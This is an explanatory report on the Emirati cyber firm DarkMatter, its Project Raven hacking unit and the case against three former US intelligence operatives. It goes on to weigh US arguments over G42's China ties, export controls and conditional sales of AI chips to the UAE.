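# DarkMatter, Faisal Al Bannai and US security concerns about G42

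## What DarkMatter was and what became of it

DarkMatter was a cybersecurity company in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its founder, Faisal Al Bannai, later led Abu Dhabi's state council for technology research. From 2016 to 2019, a unit inside the company hacked computers and phones around the world for the UAE government. Americans trained in US intelligence agencies helped run the unit, and three of them later admitted breaking US export and hacking laws. The company broke up after the press exposed the hacking in 2019. Members of Congress have since raised its history in arguments over Group 42 Holding (G42), an Abu Dhabi artificial intelligence company that wants advanced American chips. By some accounts, G42 took over much of what remained of DarkMatter.

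Abu Dhabi's ruling family, the Al Nahyan, largely runs security in the UAE. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed is the country's president. His younger brother, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, became deputy national security adviser in 2013 and national security adviser in early 2016. The second post put him fully in charge of Emirati intelligence, according to Wired's *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*, a January 2025 feature by Bradley Hope. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* lists him as chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund with more than $1 trillion; the country's largest bank; a conglomerate called Royal Group; and G42. Time magazine describes G42's businesses as ranging from biotechnology to surveillance, so Tahnoon oversees Emirati intelligence while chairing a company that works in the same field.

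The UAE was spying on its residents before DarkMatter existed. In 2009 the national telecom company, Etisalat, sent BlackBerry owners spyware disguised as a "performance update", which the phones' maker exposed. Two years later, after the Arab Spring uprisings, the authorities convicted a handful of Emirati activists who had asked for political reform, pardoned them, and then kept them under surveillance. Wired found no evidence that Tahnoon was directly involved in the BlackBerry spyware, and reports that Emirati spying grew to an "industrial scale" around the time of his 2013 appointment.

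### The company and its client

The U.S. State Department's *Administrative Debarment under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a public notice about three of DarkMatter's American employees, described the firm as a "privately held technology and cyber services company" that supplied cyber services to the UAE government. Hope, in Wired, called it effectively state-owned and wrote of "signs" that Tahnoon's Royal Group ultimately controlled it, but did not say what the signs were.

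Both descriptions could be right, since a firm can have private owners on paper and still work to a government's orders. There is good evidence that DarkMatter took such orders, but no comparable evidence for the ownership claim. Marc Baier, a veteran of the US National Security Agency (NSA), was the senior American in DarkMatter's hacking unit. According to the U.S. State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) to him, his duties included taking orders and tasks from the UAE government and reporting back to it. The department drew its facts mainly from a statement that Baier had accepted as true under oath.

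Al Bannai's part in the hacking is harder to establish. He founded the company that housed the unit, which does not by itself show what he ordered or knew. The department wrote that Baier advised "executives at DarkMatter", but it named no Emirati executive in either its letter to Baier or the public notice.

As well as targeting individuals, the firm planned to install surveillance equipment in public places across the country, according to a 2016 email to Simone Margaritelli, an Italian security researcher it was trying to recruit. Hope reported the plan but not whether DarkMatter carried it out.

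### Project Raven

The hacking unit grew out of Project Raven, a surveillance programme that began under American management. Accounts of its early years differ. According to Wired, it began in 2008 under a contract with Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and with the NSA's approval, and a US contractor called CyberPoint took over around 2014. Brandon Van Grack and Joseph Folio, two former Justice Department lawyers who relied on an investigation by the news agency Reuters, write that the UAE hired CyberPoint in 2009. In both accounts, CyberPoint ran the programme until late 2015, when DarkMatter took over.

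The State Department had approved an agreement under which CyberPoint, a Baltimore firm, could help the UAE collect information from communications systems inside and outside the country, according to *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021). The agreement barred CyberPoint from targeting Americans. The company staffed the team with more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives. The team's client was the National Electronic Security Authority, the UAE's counterpart to the NSA. According to Wired, the recruits came for tax-free salaries, housing stipends and a chance to fight terrorism.

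New staff first heard that the job was defensive. In a second briefing, they learned that they would be supporting offensive operations, according to nine former team members who spoke to Reuters. The first targets belonged to the Islamic State. The list later grew to include foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists. The team also began collecting Americans' communications, including, by one report, emails of Michelle Obama, then First Lady. Some staff objected and helped write a policy for handling Americans' data, but their colleagues did not always follow it.

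In late 2015 and early 2016, the UAE government moved its contracts from CyberPoint to a competitor, DarkMatter. DarkMatter lacked the expertise to do the work, so it hired CyberPoint's American managers at higher pay. They became the core of a new group inside DarkMatter, with Baier as its senior American executive. The group worked in the same building and at the same terminals as before. Wired reported that staff had to join DarkMatter or leave, and that the offices were two floors from the UAE's version of the NSA.

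The U.S. State Department said that under DarkMatter the group gained access to data from "thousands of targets around the world". The department did not identify them in its letter to Baier, so the public knows about the victims only from journalists and former staff. The best-known victim is Ahmed Mansoor, one of the Emiratis who had written in favour of democratic reform. Wired reported that DarkMatter operatives listened to his family's conversations at home in 2016. Middle East Eye's *State Department reaches settlements with ex-US intel operatives who worked for UAE* (2022) repeats Reuters' finding that the targets also included a BBC television host and a Yemeni activist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize.

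Disgruntled employees, campaign groups and reporters began to reveal DarkMatter's secrets in 2017, according to Van Grack and Folio. In 2019 Reuters published an investigation that cited former staff on the record. One of them, Lori Stroud, called herself "officially the bad kind of spy" and said she had found herself working for a foreign intelligence service that targeted Americans.

### The case against three former employees

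On 14 September 2021 the US Justice Department announced charges against Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, all former CyberPoint managers who had moved to DarkMatter. The two counts covered only their work at DarkMatter. The first was conspiracy to violate the Arms Export Control Act and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which require Americans to get the State Department's permission to provide defence services, including some intelligence work, to foreigners. The second was conspiracy to commit computer fraud and access device fraud, that is, to break into other people's machines and use stolen credentials. Prosecutors had never before charged hacking as an ITAR violation.

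The men knew about the licensing requirement. CyberPoint's staff and lawyers had told Baier that he would need his own approval to do the same job at DarkMatter, but he never applied. The State Department later said it would have refused permission for some of the work anyway.

The three avoided trial by signing a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the government files charges but agrees to drop them after a set period, here three years, if the defendants keep to the terms. They admitted the conduct and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. They also agreed to pay a total of $1.685 million, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*, and had three years to pay it, according to Axios' *3 ex-U.S. intelligence officials confess to hacking for UAE* (2021). A summary by the research integrity office of George Mason University puts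 the individual sums at between $335,000 and $750,000, which leaves $600,000 for the third man. All three lost their security clearances for life and accepted limits on future jobs.

Van Grack and Folio called this "extraordinarily lenient" and offered an explanation. If CyberPoint's team had already spied on activists and collected Americans' messages while it held a US licence, the defendants could have argued that they thought the later work was lawful too. Many other Americans at both companies had done similar things, and prosecutors had not charged them. Despite the warnings, it would have been difficult to prove that these three knew they were breaking the law. The two lawyers' explanation is plausible, though it is not the department's stated reason. It also means that some of the conduct that made DarkMatter notorious probably began under CyberPoint, an American contractor.

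The State Department took separate action later. It had not yet acted when Van Grack and Folio wrote in October 2021, and they took this as a possible sign that it had ruled out milder civil settlements. In August 2022 it announced such settlements with all three men in *U.S. Department of State Concludes Settlements of Alleged Export Violations* (2022). It debarred them for three years from taking part in any business covered by the ITAR, and they stay barred after that until they apply for reinstatement and the department agrees. Baier settled "without admitting or denying" the allegations, which is odd because he had already admitted the underlying facts to the Justice Department.

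Accounts of the case sometimes confuse the two settlements. In a letter asking the Commerce Department to restrict G42, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) stated that the State Department had fined former DarkMatter employees. The fines came from the agreement with the Justice Department. The State Department could have sought civil penalties of up to about $1.27 million per violation, but the only sanction it announced was debarment.

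### Where the people and the business went

Hope wrote in Wired that after the scandal, DarkMatter and Project Raven "were painstakingly broken down, scattered, rebranded" and absorbed by other companies and government departments. He wrote that many of the pieces and people ended up at G42. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper the Washington think tank CSIS published after a research trip to the UAE in late 2024, similarly says that DarkMatter was dissolved and "reportedly subsumed in large parts by G42".

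CSIS was probably repeating the Wired feature's claim rather than confirming it independently, since its sentence comes directly after a description of the feature and uses the word "reportedly". Hope published no list of staff, contracts or assets that changed hands. For the earlier move from CyberPoint to DarkMatter, the State Department used admitted facts to set out who moved, when, and into which premises. No evidence of that quality exists for the move to G42.

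G42 also can't simply be DarkMatter under a new name, because the two companies existed side by side for at least most of a year. G42 was founded in 2018, and the three Americans were still working at DarkMatter in November 2019.

By far the firmest link between DarkMatter and G42 is Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, who earlier held leadership posts at Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name. The House committee stated that he held these posts, based on documents it had reviewed. Wired reported, without naming Pegasus, that a DarkMatter subsidiary had worked especially closely with Chinese companies, that its chief executive went on to run G42, and that the subsidiary itself appeared to have become part of G42. The committee added, citing the news site The Wire China, that Pegasus had opened a Beijing subsidiary with Xiao as executive director.

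Xiao studied computer science at Hawaii Pacific University and was a senior executive at the American software company MicroStrategy, according to Wired and his official biography, *Peng Xiao*, on the website of M42, an Abu Dhabi health company he chairs. He was once a US citizen but gave up his American passport for an Emirati one, which the UAE very rarely grants to foreigners.

G42 has publicly denied any connection with DarkMatter. The denial may be defensible if it refers only to corporate ownership, but if it also covers personnel, it is hard to reconcile with Xiao's career. The House committee overstated the connection in January 2024 when it described DarkMatter, in the present tense, as "a corporate affiliate of G42", years after the Abu Dhabi firm had broken up. The committee may have been referring to five companies it listed in mainland China and Hong Kong with DarkMatter in their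 names, but a list of names does not show who owned them or whether they were still trading.

G42 also arguably continued DarkMatter's type of work. In 2019 millions of people in the UAE installed ToTok, a messaging app that allowed internet calls, which the country blocks on most other services. The data went to Pax AI, a G42 subsidiary where Xiao worked on the project. Pax AI had its offices in the same building as the intelligence agency, as DarkMatter's hackers once did. A single unnamed engineer, who was at G42 at the time and in a position to know, told Wired that software searched the chats for anything the government might find suspicious. ToTok's representatives denied that it was spyware, and G42 declined to discuss the details. If the engineer's account is right, G42 was doing surveillance for the same client as DarkMatter by other means, whether or not it had inherited anything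 from DarkMatter.

The case for G42's current cybersecurity business as a successor to DarkMatter is weaker. G42 has bought CPX, an Abu Dhabi security firm that says it was founded in 2022. G42 said the purchase would help protect its own AI systems and its customers, and did not mention DarkMatter. CPX is a reasonable place to look for former DarkMatter staff because it belongs to G42 and is in the same business and city, but the purchase is not evidence that any went there.

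## The case for restricting G42

Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), made the most detailed public case against G42 in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo dated 3 January 2024, which the committee published on 9 January. He asked her department to investigate G42 and to consider adding it and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified US goods and technology. He also asked the department to explain in detail, by 2 February, any decision not to list one of the companies.

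Gallagher argued that G42 worked "extensively" with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies while doing business with American technology firms, and that American technology could therefore reach China through it. He linked G42 to DarkMatter mainly through the career of Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive.

### What the Entity List does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first published the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes. Each entry states which items need a licence. For some companies, that means everything covered by US export rules, including ordinary goods that could otherwise be shipped to the same country without a licence, according to BIS's *Entity List* guidance. Listed companies also lose almost all licence exceptions, which are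 standing permissions to ship without applying. A listing therefore lets the government refuse any sale that needs a licence, but does not itself ban sales.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides whom to list. Under the BIS rules, they need only reasonably believe that a company poses a "significant risk" of becoming involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. Gallagher did not have to prove, and did not try to prove, that G42 had already passed American technology to China.

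He had good reason to name the subsidiaries, because listing a parent company did not automatically cover the firms it owned. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover firms at least half owned by listed companies, but it soon suspended the rule. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### The evidence in the letter

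Gallagher's broadest charge was that Xiao ran or belonged to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that helped China's military and contributed to human rights abuses. His only source was "documents reviewed by the Committee", which he did not describe.

He gave Xiao's leadership posts at Pegasus, the DarkMatter subsidiary, as an example, and those posts are easy to confirm. The Wire China, whose investigation he cited, found that Xiao became Pegasus's chief executive in 2015. Two years later, Pegasus agreed to develop "smart city" and public safety technology with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company now under US sanctions.

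Gallagher gave no source for calling DarkMatter a "corporate affiliate" of G42, although some public evidence of a link was available. In *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok*, Gambrell (2020) reported for the Associated Press that Pegasus was operating under a new name, Pax AI, and that G42's website listed Pax AI as a subsidiary. Other former DarkMatter and Pegasus employees worked at G42, according to their LinkedIn profiles. The Wire China also found that the general manager of a G42 company in Beijing supervised Pegasus's Chinese branch. This fits Wired's report that Xiao's old company had apparently become part of G42.

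G42 told Gambrell that it "has no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever" and did not answer his further questions.

The Wire China had named seven of the 13 companies on Gallagher's list, but none of the five with DarkMatter in their names, so the part of the request that refers most directly to DarkMatter has the least public evidence behind it.

Gallagher's claims about Huawei and BGI, a Chinese genetics company, are much better sourced. His footnotes cite several press reports, such as *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (2023), by Mark Mazzetti and Edward Wong of the New York Times. They reported that the CIA and other agencies had issued warnings about G42's work with Chinese companies, including Huawei, which had helped build G42's computing infrastructure. Two officials also described intelligence reports that G42's dealings could give the Chinese government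 the genetic data of millions of Americans and others.

The concern about genetic data came partly from the pandemic. In 2020 G42 distributed BGI's Covid-19 tests, and the UAE government donated tens of thousands of them to Nevada. US officials warned the state not to use them. In March 2023 the Commerce Department put several BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List, citing the risk that their work would aid Chinese government surveillance.

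G42 did not answer the Times' questions about particular Chinese partners. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive, said the company had begun talks with Microsoft in late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure, and that it complied fully with US rules.

Gallagher inferred two dangers from these relationships. G42 could lend BGI the computing power to analyse the genetic data BGI had collected, and Huawei could use advanced American chips through G42's cloud services without taking delivery of any. The second danger arose from a real gap in the rules. BIS moved to close it only in November 2026, when it began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

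Gallagher also asked BIS to look at universities. Xiao held a leadership post at an Abu Dhabi AI university alongside Eric Xing, whose company Petuum had signed a research agreement with G42. Another researcher, Song-Chun Zhu, had done Pentagon-funded work at the University of California, Los Angeles, while taking part in a Chinese government recruitment scheme. Gallagher took this from a Newsweek investigation. He also called Zhu one of DarkMatter's lead research collaborators, but gave no source for that. In a summary released with the letter, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), the House Select Committee on the CCP accused a Chinese scientist, evidently Zhu, of having stolen the research. Gallagher did not allege theft in the letter itself. He described connections between people, and cited no case in which technology had moved from these universities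 to China through G42.

G42 replied on 11 January with its *Statement on the New York Times article*, which "categorically" denied the allegations about the Chinese government and military. The statement called partnerships with Chinese companies standard practice in the industry and said that G42's strategy in advanced technology since 2022 had been not to engage with Chinese companies. It did not mention DarkMatter. In 2023, however, G42's investment arm, 42X Fund, bought about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, so the claim about its strategy holds only if buying shares in a technology company does not count as engaging with it.

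### The messaging app

Gallagher left out ToTok, the messaging app through which G42 allegedly collected users' conversations for the Emirati authorities. Mazzetti and Wong reported that American intelligence agencies had identified it as a spying tool. Apple and Google removed it from their app stores in December 2019. Fortune (2019) repeated a New York Times finding that linked ToTok's publisher, Breej Holding, to DarkMatter.

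Ownership records link ToTok to G42 and to the family of its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. Gambrell found that an Abu Dhabi company registry listed G42 as ToTok's only shareholder, and G42 confirmed that it held the shares. Bill Marczak, who studies Emirati surveillance at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, identified Breej's only director as Tahnoon's adopted son. The US embassy and consulates told their staff to delete the app from government devices.

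Giacomo Ziani, a co-founder of ToTok, denied that the app collected conversations and said he knew nothing of any link to Emirati intelligence. He said some of its code came from YeeCall, a Chinese app. YeeCall's Beijing company was on Gallagher's list, so Gallagher was asking Commerce to review a ToTok supplier, but he did not mention the alleged surveillance through ToTok.

### The Chinese investments

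In February 2024, 42X Fund told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China". Gallagher welcomed the news and said "there is no such thing as a private company in China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

Five months later Bloomberg (2024) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that a new Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, had taken over management of the fund, which still had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Tahnoon also oversees Lunate, which belongs to a conglomerate majority-owned by Royal Group, G42's parent company. G42 referred questions to the fund, which did not respond, and Lunate declined to comment.

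*American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, said the reporting suggested an attempt to "obfuscate" G42's ties to Beijing. Bloomberg wrote more cautiously that the move raised questions about the spirit of G42's secret agreement with Washington, but that nobody outside the talks knew exactly what G42 had promised to do with the assets. A minority stake in ByteDance doesn't give China any American chips, but the transfer is evidence of how Tahnoon's companies treat a promise to leave China. G42 could say it had sold the assets while Tahnoon still controlled them.

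CSIS, whose researchers discussed the divestment with G42, also noted that G42's partner in Microsoft's UAE data centres had ties to China, even if G42 itself had broken with the country completely. The state telecom company e&, formerly Etisalat, owned 40 percent of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. In February 2024 e& signed an agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, including data centres.

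Two days after the Lunate report, two House committee chairmen asked the White House for an official intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese Communist Party and military, citing Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the company (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). They were John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher as chairman of the Select Committee, and Michael McCaul of the Foreign Affairs Committee. They wanted the assessment before G42 received any technology, and much stronger safeguards for the second phase of the deal, which would involve sensitive exports. They also wrote that G42 and its affiliates had active ties to entities helping China evade US sanctions and export controls, but did not name those entities.

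By then, the House Select Committee on the CCP had softened its public position. In its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024), it conceded that the deal "could be very positive for America" but warned that it might open a "backdoor" to China. The committee no longer called for a blacklisting, only for a delay until Congress and the executive branch had vetted the agreement.

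### The missile report

The most serious allegation came out in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei. China had reportedly used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two of the newspaper's sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. US officials feared that the upgrade would help Chinese fighter pilots against American ones in a war over Taiwan.

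G42 called these "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025). US officials disagreed about whether G42 knew the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

If the report is right, G42 made a transfer to a Chinese company that benefited China's military. Gallagher's letter had described no such transfer. But the public has only unnamed officials' accounts of the intelligence. The Senate Democrats made the charge more serious by calling what G42 supplied "U.S. technology", but neither Middle East Eye nor The Week said it was American in their accounts of the Financial Times story. Its origin matters because US export controls mainly cover American goods and know-how. A transfer of G42's own software would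 be a reason to distrust the company, but not evidence that it had already diverted American technology.

Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, acknowledged that the report was unconfirmed. In the foundation's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), he still urged the government to review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, and even revoking existing licences. Biden administration officials had the same intelligence by 2022 and chose to bargain instead. Raimondo reportedly told the Emiratis, "one strike and you're out".

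### The World Liberty Financial deal

Since early 2026 Democrats have added an argument about President Trump's finances. Four days before his inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The Senate Democrats, relying on the Wall Street Journal, say the first payments were about $187 million to Trump family entities and $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's five-member board. In May 2025 the administration announced a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could get up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

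On 11 February 2026, 15 lawmakers, including the House Oversight Democrats (2026), asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate whether the investment had influenced the chip licences. They wanted to know whether the White House had made the decision, whether career staff had raised objections, and whether BIS had assessed the security risks first.

Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, answered the allegation at a congressional hearing that month. He rejected the premise that the UAE had obtained something it could not otherwise have had, because the administration wants to export AI chips anyway. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties with China. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that no investigator has found improper conduct.

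Helberg's answer explains why the administration might have approved exports to the UAE in general. It is less convincing about G42, since officials could have limited the exports to American companies operating there. The deal gives critics a reason to doubt the administration's assurances about G42, though it is not evidence that the company leaks technology.

### Surveillance or China

Most of the case against G42 is about China. Gallagher described DarkMatter's spyware in a few sentences, and the committee left DarkMatter out of its summary of his findings. Moolenaar and McCaul did not name DarkMatter either. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, an account of a Wall Street Journal investigation published in July 2026, describes China as Washington's biggest concern and Xiao's past at DarkMatter as an additional one.

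DarkMatter is more relevant to whether Washington can take Xiao at his word. In Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*, a longer account of the same investigation, Xiao is one of the main reasons for American suspicion. While G42 was negotiating for chips, US intelligence found facts that contradicted his promises. The CIA's station chief in Abu Dhabi quietly told Xiao or Emirati officials, and the problems soon disappeared. An opponent of the chip sales could reasonably conclude that G42 fixed the problems Washington found, and wonder whether Washington had missed others.

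A separate case against G42 concerns surveillance, and it would stand even if no American chip ever helped China. Marczak raised it with The Wire China, asking whether G42 uses what its partners supply only for business or also for Emirati intelligence. Selling Chinese shares and scrapping Huawei equipment would not settle that question, because G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. Members of Congress have given this argument little attention. The Commerce Department accepts surveillance as a reason to blacklist a company, as it did with BGI's subsidiaries, but in that case it was worried about surveillance by China, not by a partner of the United States.

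## The case for supplying G42 under conditions

People who favour selling chips to G42 mostly accept that its Chinese ties were a problem, but argue that Washington can do more about those ties by selling than by refusing. G42 badly wants American chips, so the US government can demand changes before each sale and keep checking afterwards. If Washington refuses, the UAE may buy from China and have little reason to listen to it.

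According to CSIS, the Biden administration assumed that foreign governments would tolerate licence conditions to get American technology. CSIS's researchers supported the Microsoft-led projects in the UAE and advised caution about G42's larger plans. The UAE government paid travel costs for some members of their delegation, but it did not fund the research or have any say in the paper.

Supporters warn that the UAE will turn to China, but they also say that China cannot make enough advanced chips to replace American ones. If China can't supply them, the Emirati threat to go elsewhere is weak, and Washington can ask for a lot. Emirati officials told CSIS that they were willing to break with China in AI mainly because they thought the United States was ahead. That is a good reason for Washington to bargain while the lead lasts, and to seek strict terms rather than generous ones.

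### The break with Chinese suppliers

Jonny Gannon, the CIA officer who passed Washington's concerns to the Emiratis, had gone to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether the United States could trust G42 with its technology, according to *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation. That December, Xiao told the Financial Times that his company could not work with both sides.

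A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in three Chinese technology firms, ByteDance, xFusion and Honor, a month earlier. G42 also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei's. A representative admitted that much of the equipment had already lost a good deal of its value, so the real loss was smaller. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's sites and seen workers removing Huawei equipment.

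The scrapped hardware is better evidence of a break with China than the share sales. Sheikh Tahnoon could move shares to another company he oversees, as he reportedly did with Lunate, but to reverse the hardware's removal, G42 would have to buy and install Huawei equipment again. But the outside witnesses worked for Microsoft, which wanted the partnership to go ahead.

CSIS thought it odd that China had not complained in public, since it had retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment. CSIS suggested that the two governments might have a quiet understanding. China could equally have stayed silent to protect its wider trade with the UAE, which the Emirati government put at $82 billion in 2023, excluding oil.

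Emirati officials never promised a general break with China. One told CSIS that "decoupling" was the right word for sensitive technology, "in that isolated part of our economy". Another called a complete break "anathema". Washington had therefore won a change of suppliers at one company in one industry.

### Microsoft's investment

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The companies also accepted a binding security agreement developed with the US and Emirati governments. TNW reports that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

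The deal reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, according to CSIS. G42 must also ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or with militaries. Of the publicly known conditions, the surveillance ban deals most directly with DarkMatter's kind of work. The ban may be hard to enforce because G42's cloud unit, Core42, encrypts data on the shared system so that foreign governments cannot read it even if they obtain it. This encryption protects Emirati medical records, but it could also make it harder for an American auditor to see what a customer is doing.

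Microsoft is also an awkward supervisor because it profits from the arrangement. When CSIS's researchers visited, G42 and its subsidiary Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft in the UAE, with room for roughly 80,000 to 90,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Microsoft and G42 had also committed to invest an initial $1 billion in Kenya. If Microsoft reported a serious breach, it would put these projects at risk.

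The researchers toured one centre and found its protections consistent with normal commercial practice. G42 said it had adopted more than 100 security controls from a US government standard, along with checks on customers who train the most advanced models. CSIS could not fully verify these measures and doubted that commercial security would be enough against a state such as China. A G42 executive complained that the cost of compliance was driving customers to competitors, which suggests that the company was spending a significant amount on it.

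In return, the US government reportedly approved licences in late 2024 for H100 chips at a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. Microsoft executives argued that more approvals would "lock" the country into American technology, because moving to another cloud system is expensive. CSIS was sceptical, since G42 has the engineers to switch and wants its software to run on many kinds of chip. G42 was already the largest customer of Cerebras, an American chip start-up, and was also buying from Qualcomm. These purchases made it less dependent on Microsoft and Nvidia, but it remained just as dependent on Washington because US export controls also cover Cerebras and Qualcomm chips.

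### The November 2025 approval

The Trump administration went further and let G42 buy chips for itself. In November 2025 it approved purchases equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, a recent and much more powerful chip, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain, a Saudi company, was allowed to buy the same amount.

The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It did not publish the requirements and wrote that BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were.

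The allowance was enough to fill one data centre of about 100 megawatts, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the sale only after pressing the UAE to keep its promises to invest in the United States. By July 2026, only a "first batch" had arrived. Licensing let Washington make demands with every shipment, though some of those demands were financial.

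### The monitoring plan

In February 2026 G42 announced a system to reassure Washington about how it used the chips. It planned to build monitoring, location checks and cryptographic tracking into its data centres, according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. Location checks could show whether someone had moved a chip out of the country, but not whether a Chinese customer was using it over the internet. The system's value therefore depends heavily on how well it tracks users.

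Helberg, the under secretary of state, praised G42's agreement to build a "common operating picture" at the hearing where he defended chip exports to the UAE. He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He also described the scheme as a voluntary pilot.

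A month later the system was still a proposal. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that, after a meeting with Emirati officials on 26 March, the State Department said G42 and its American partners "are exploring" the system as an additional mechanism. The department described another G42 system, the Regulated Technology Environment, as already operational. TNW counts the monitoring among the concessions G42 has made, but it is safer to call it an offer.

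### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS largely replaced case-by-case licences with a list of approved buyers, in the Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which licence exceptions exporters can use. It moved the UAE from two groups for countries of concern over missiles and over chemical and biological weapons to group A:5, which includes NATO members and other allies.

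Advanced chips still need a licence to enter the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user are listed in Supplement No. 8, a new list with three classes of recipient. Some listed recipients can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a broad licence exception that covers certain military goods, satellites and equipment for the oil and nuclear industries.

| Recipient | Advanced chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
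|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |

Eastland and King point out in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that BIS set no limit on the number of chips. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund that G42 helped to found.

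The government class excludes state-owned corporations and the contractors and grantees of government agencies, which leaves some doubt about whether bodies such as ATRC, Abu Dhabi's research council, qualify. It does not exclude intelligence agencies. DarkMatter hacked for an Emirati government agency, and as the rule is worded, such an agency can now buy advanced American chips without a licence.

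G42 and Core42 have the weakest position on the list because their approval ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS said that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep the approval. The commerce secretary would decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which help decide who goes on the Entity List, have no stated role in this decision.

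BIS kept its separate controls on particular end uses and end users as an important safeguard. Even after approval, an exporter may need a licence to supply G42 for a prohibited purpose.

### Cybersecurity exports

The rule also makes it easier to send American cyber tools to the UAE. Under the UAE's old country groups, exporters could not use parts of ACE, the licence exception for cybersecurity exports, to ship there. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* lists ACE among seven exceptions, besides STA, that exporters may now use for various goods that previously needed a licence.

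BIS wrote only that "additional provisions" of ACE would become available. It did not explain which tools or buyers those provisions cover, or mention the UAE's record of hacking activists and journalists.

The July rule amends the Commerce Department's regulations but not the State Department's ITAR, so it does not legalise what DarkMatter's American staff did. Americans who wanted to run a similar hacking unit for the UAE would still need the State Department's approval.

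### Talks on American ownership

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said G42 had made no final decision. G42 would not comment on confidential discussions. No sale appears to have followed by early December.

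G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but they do not control it. TNW argues that majority ownership would settle the question for good because, unlike a licence, it "does not need renewing".

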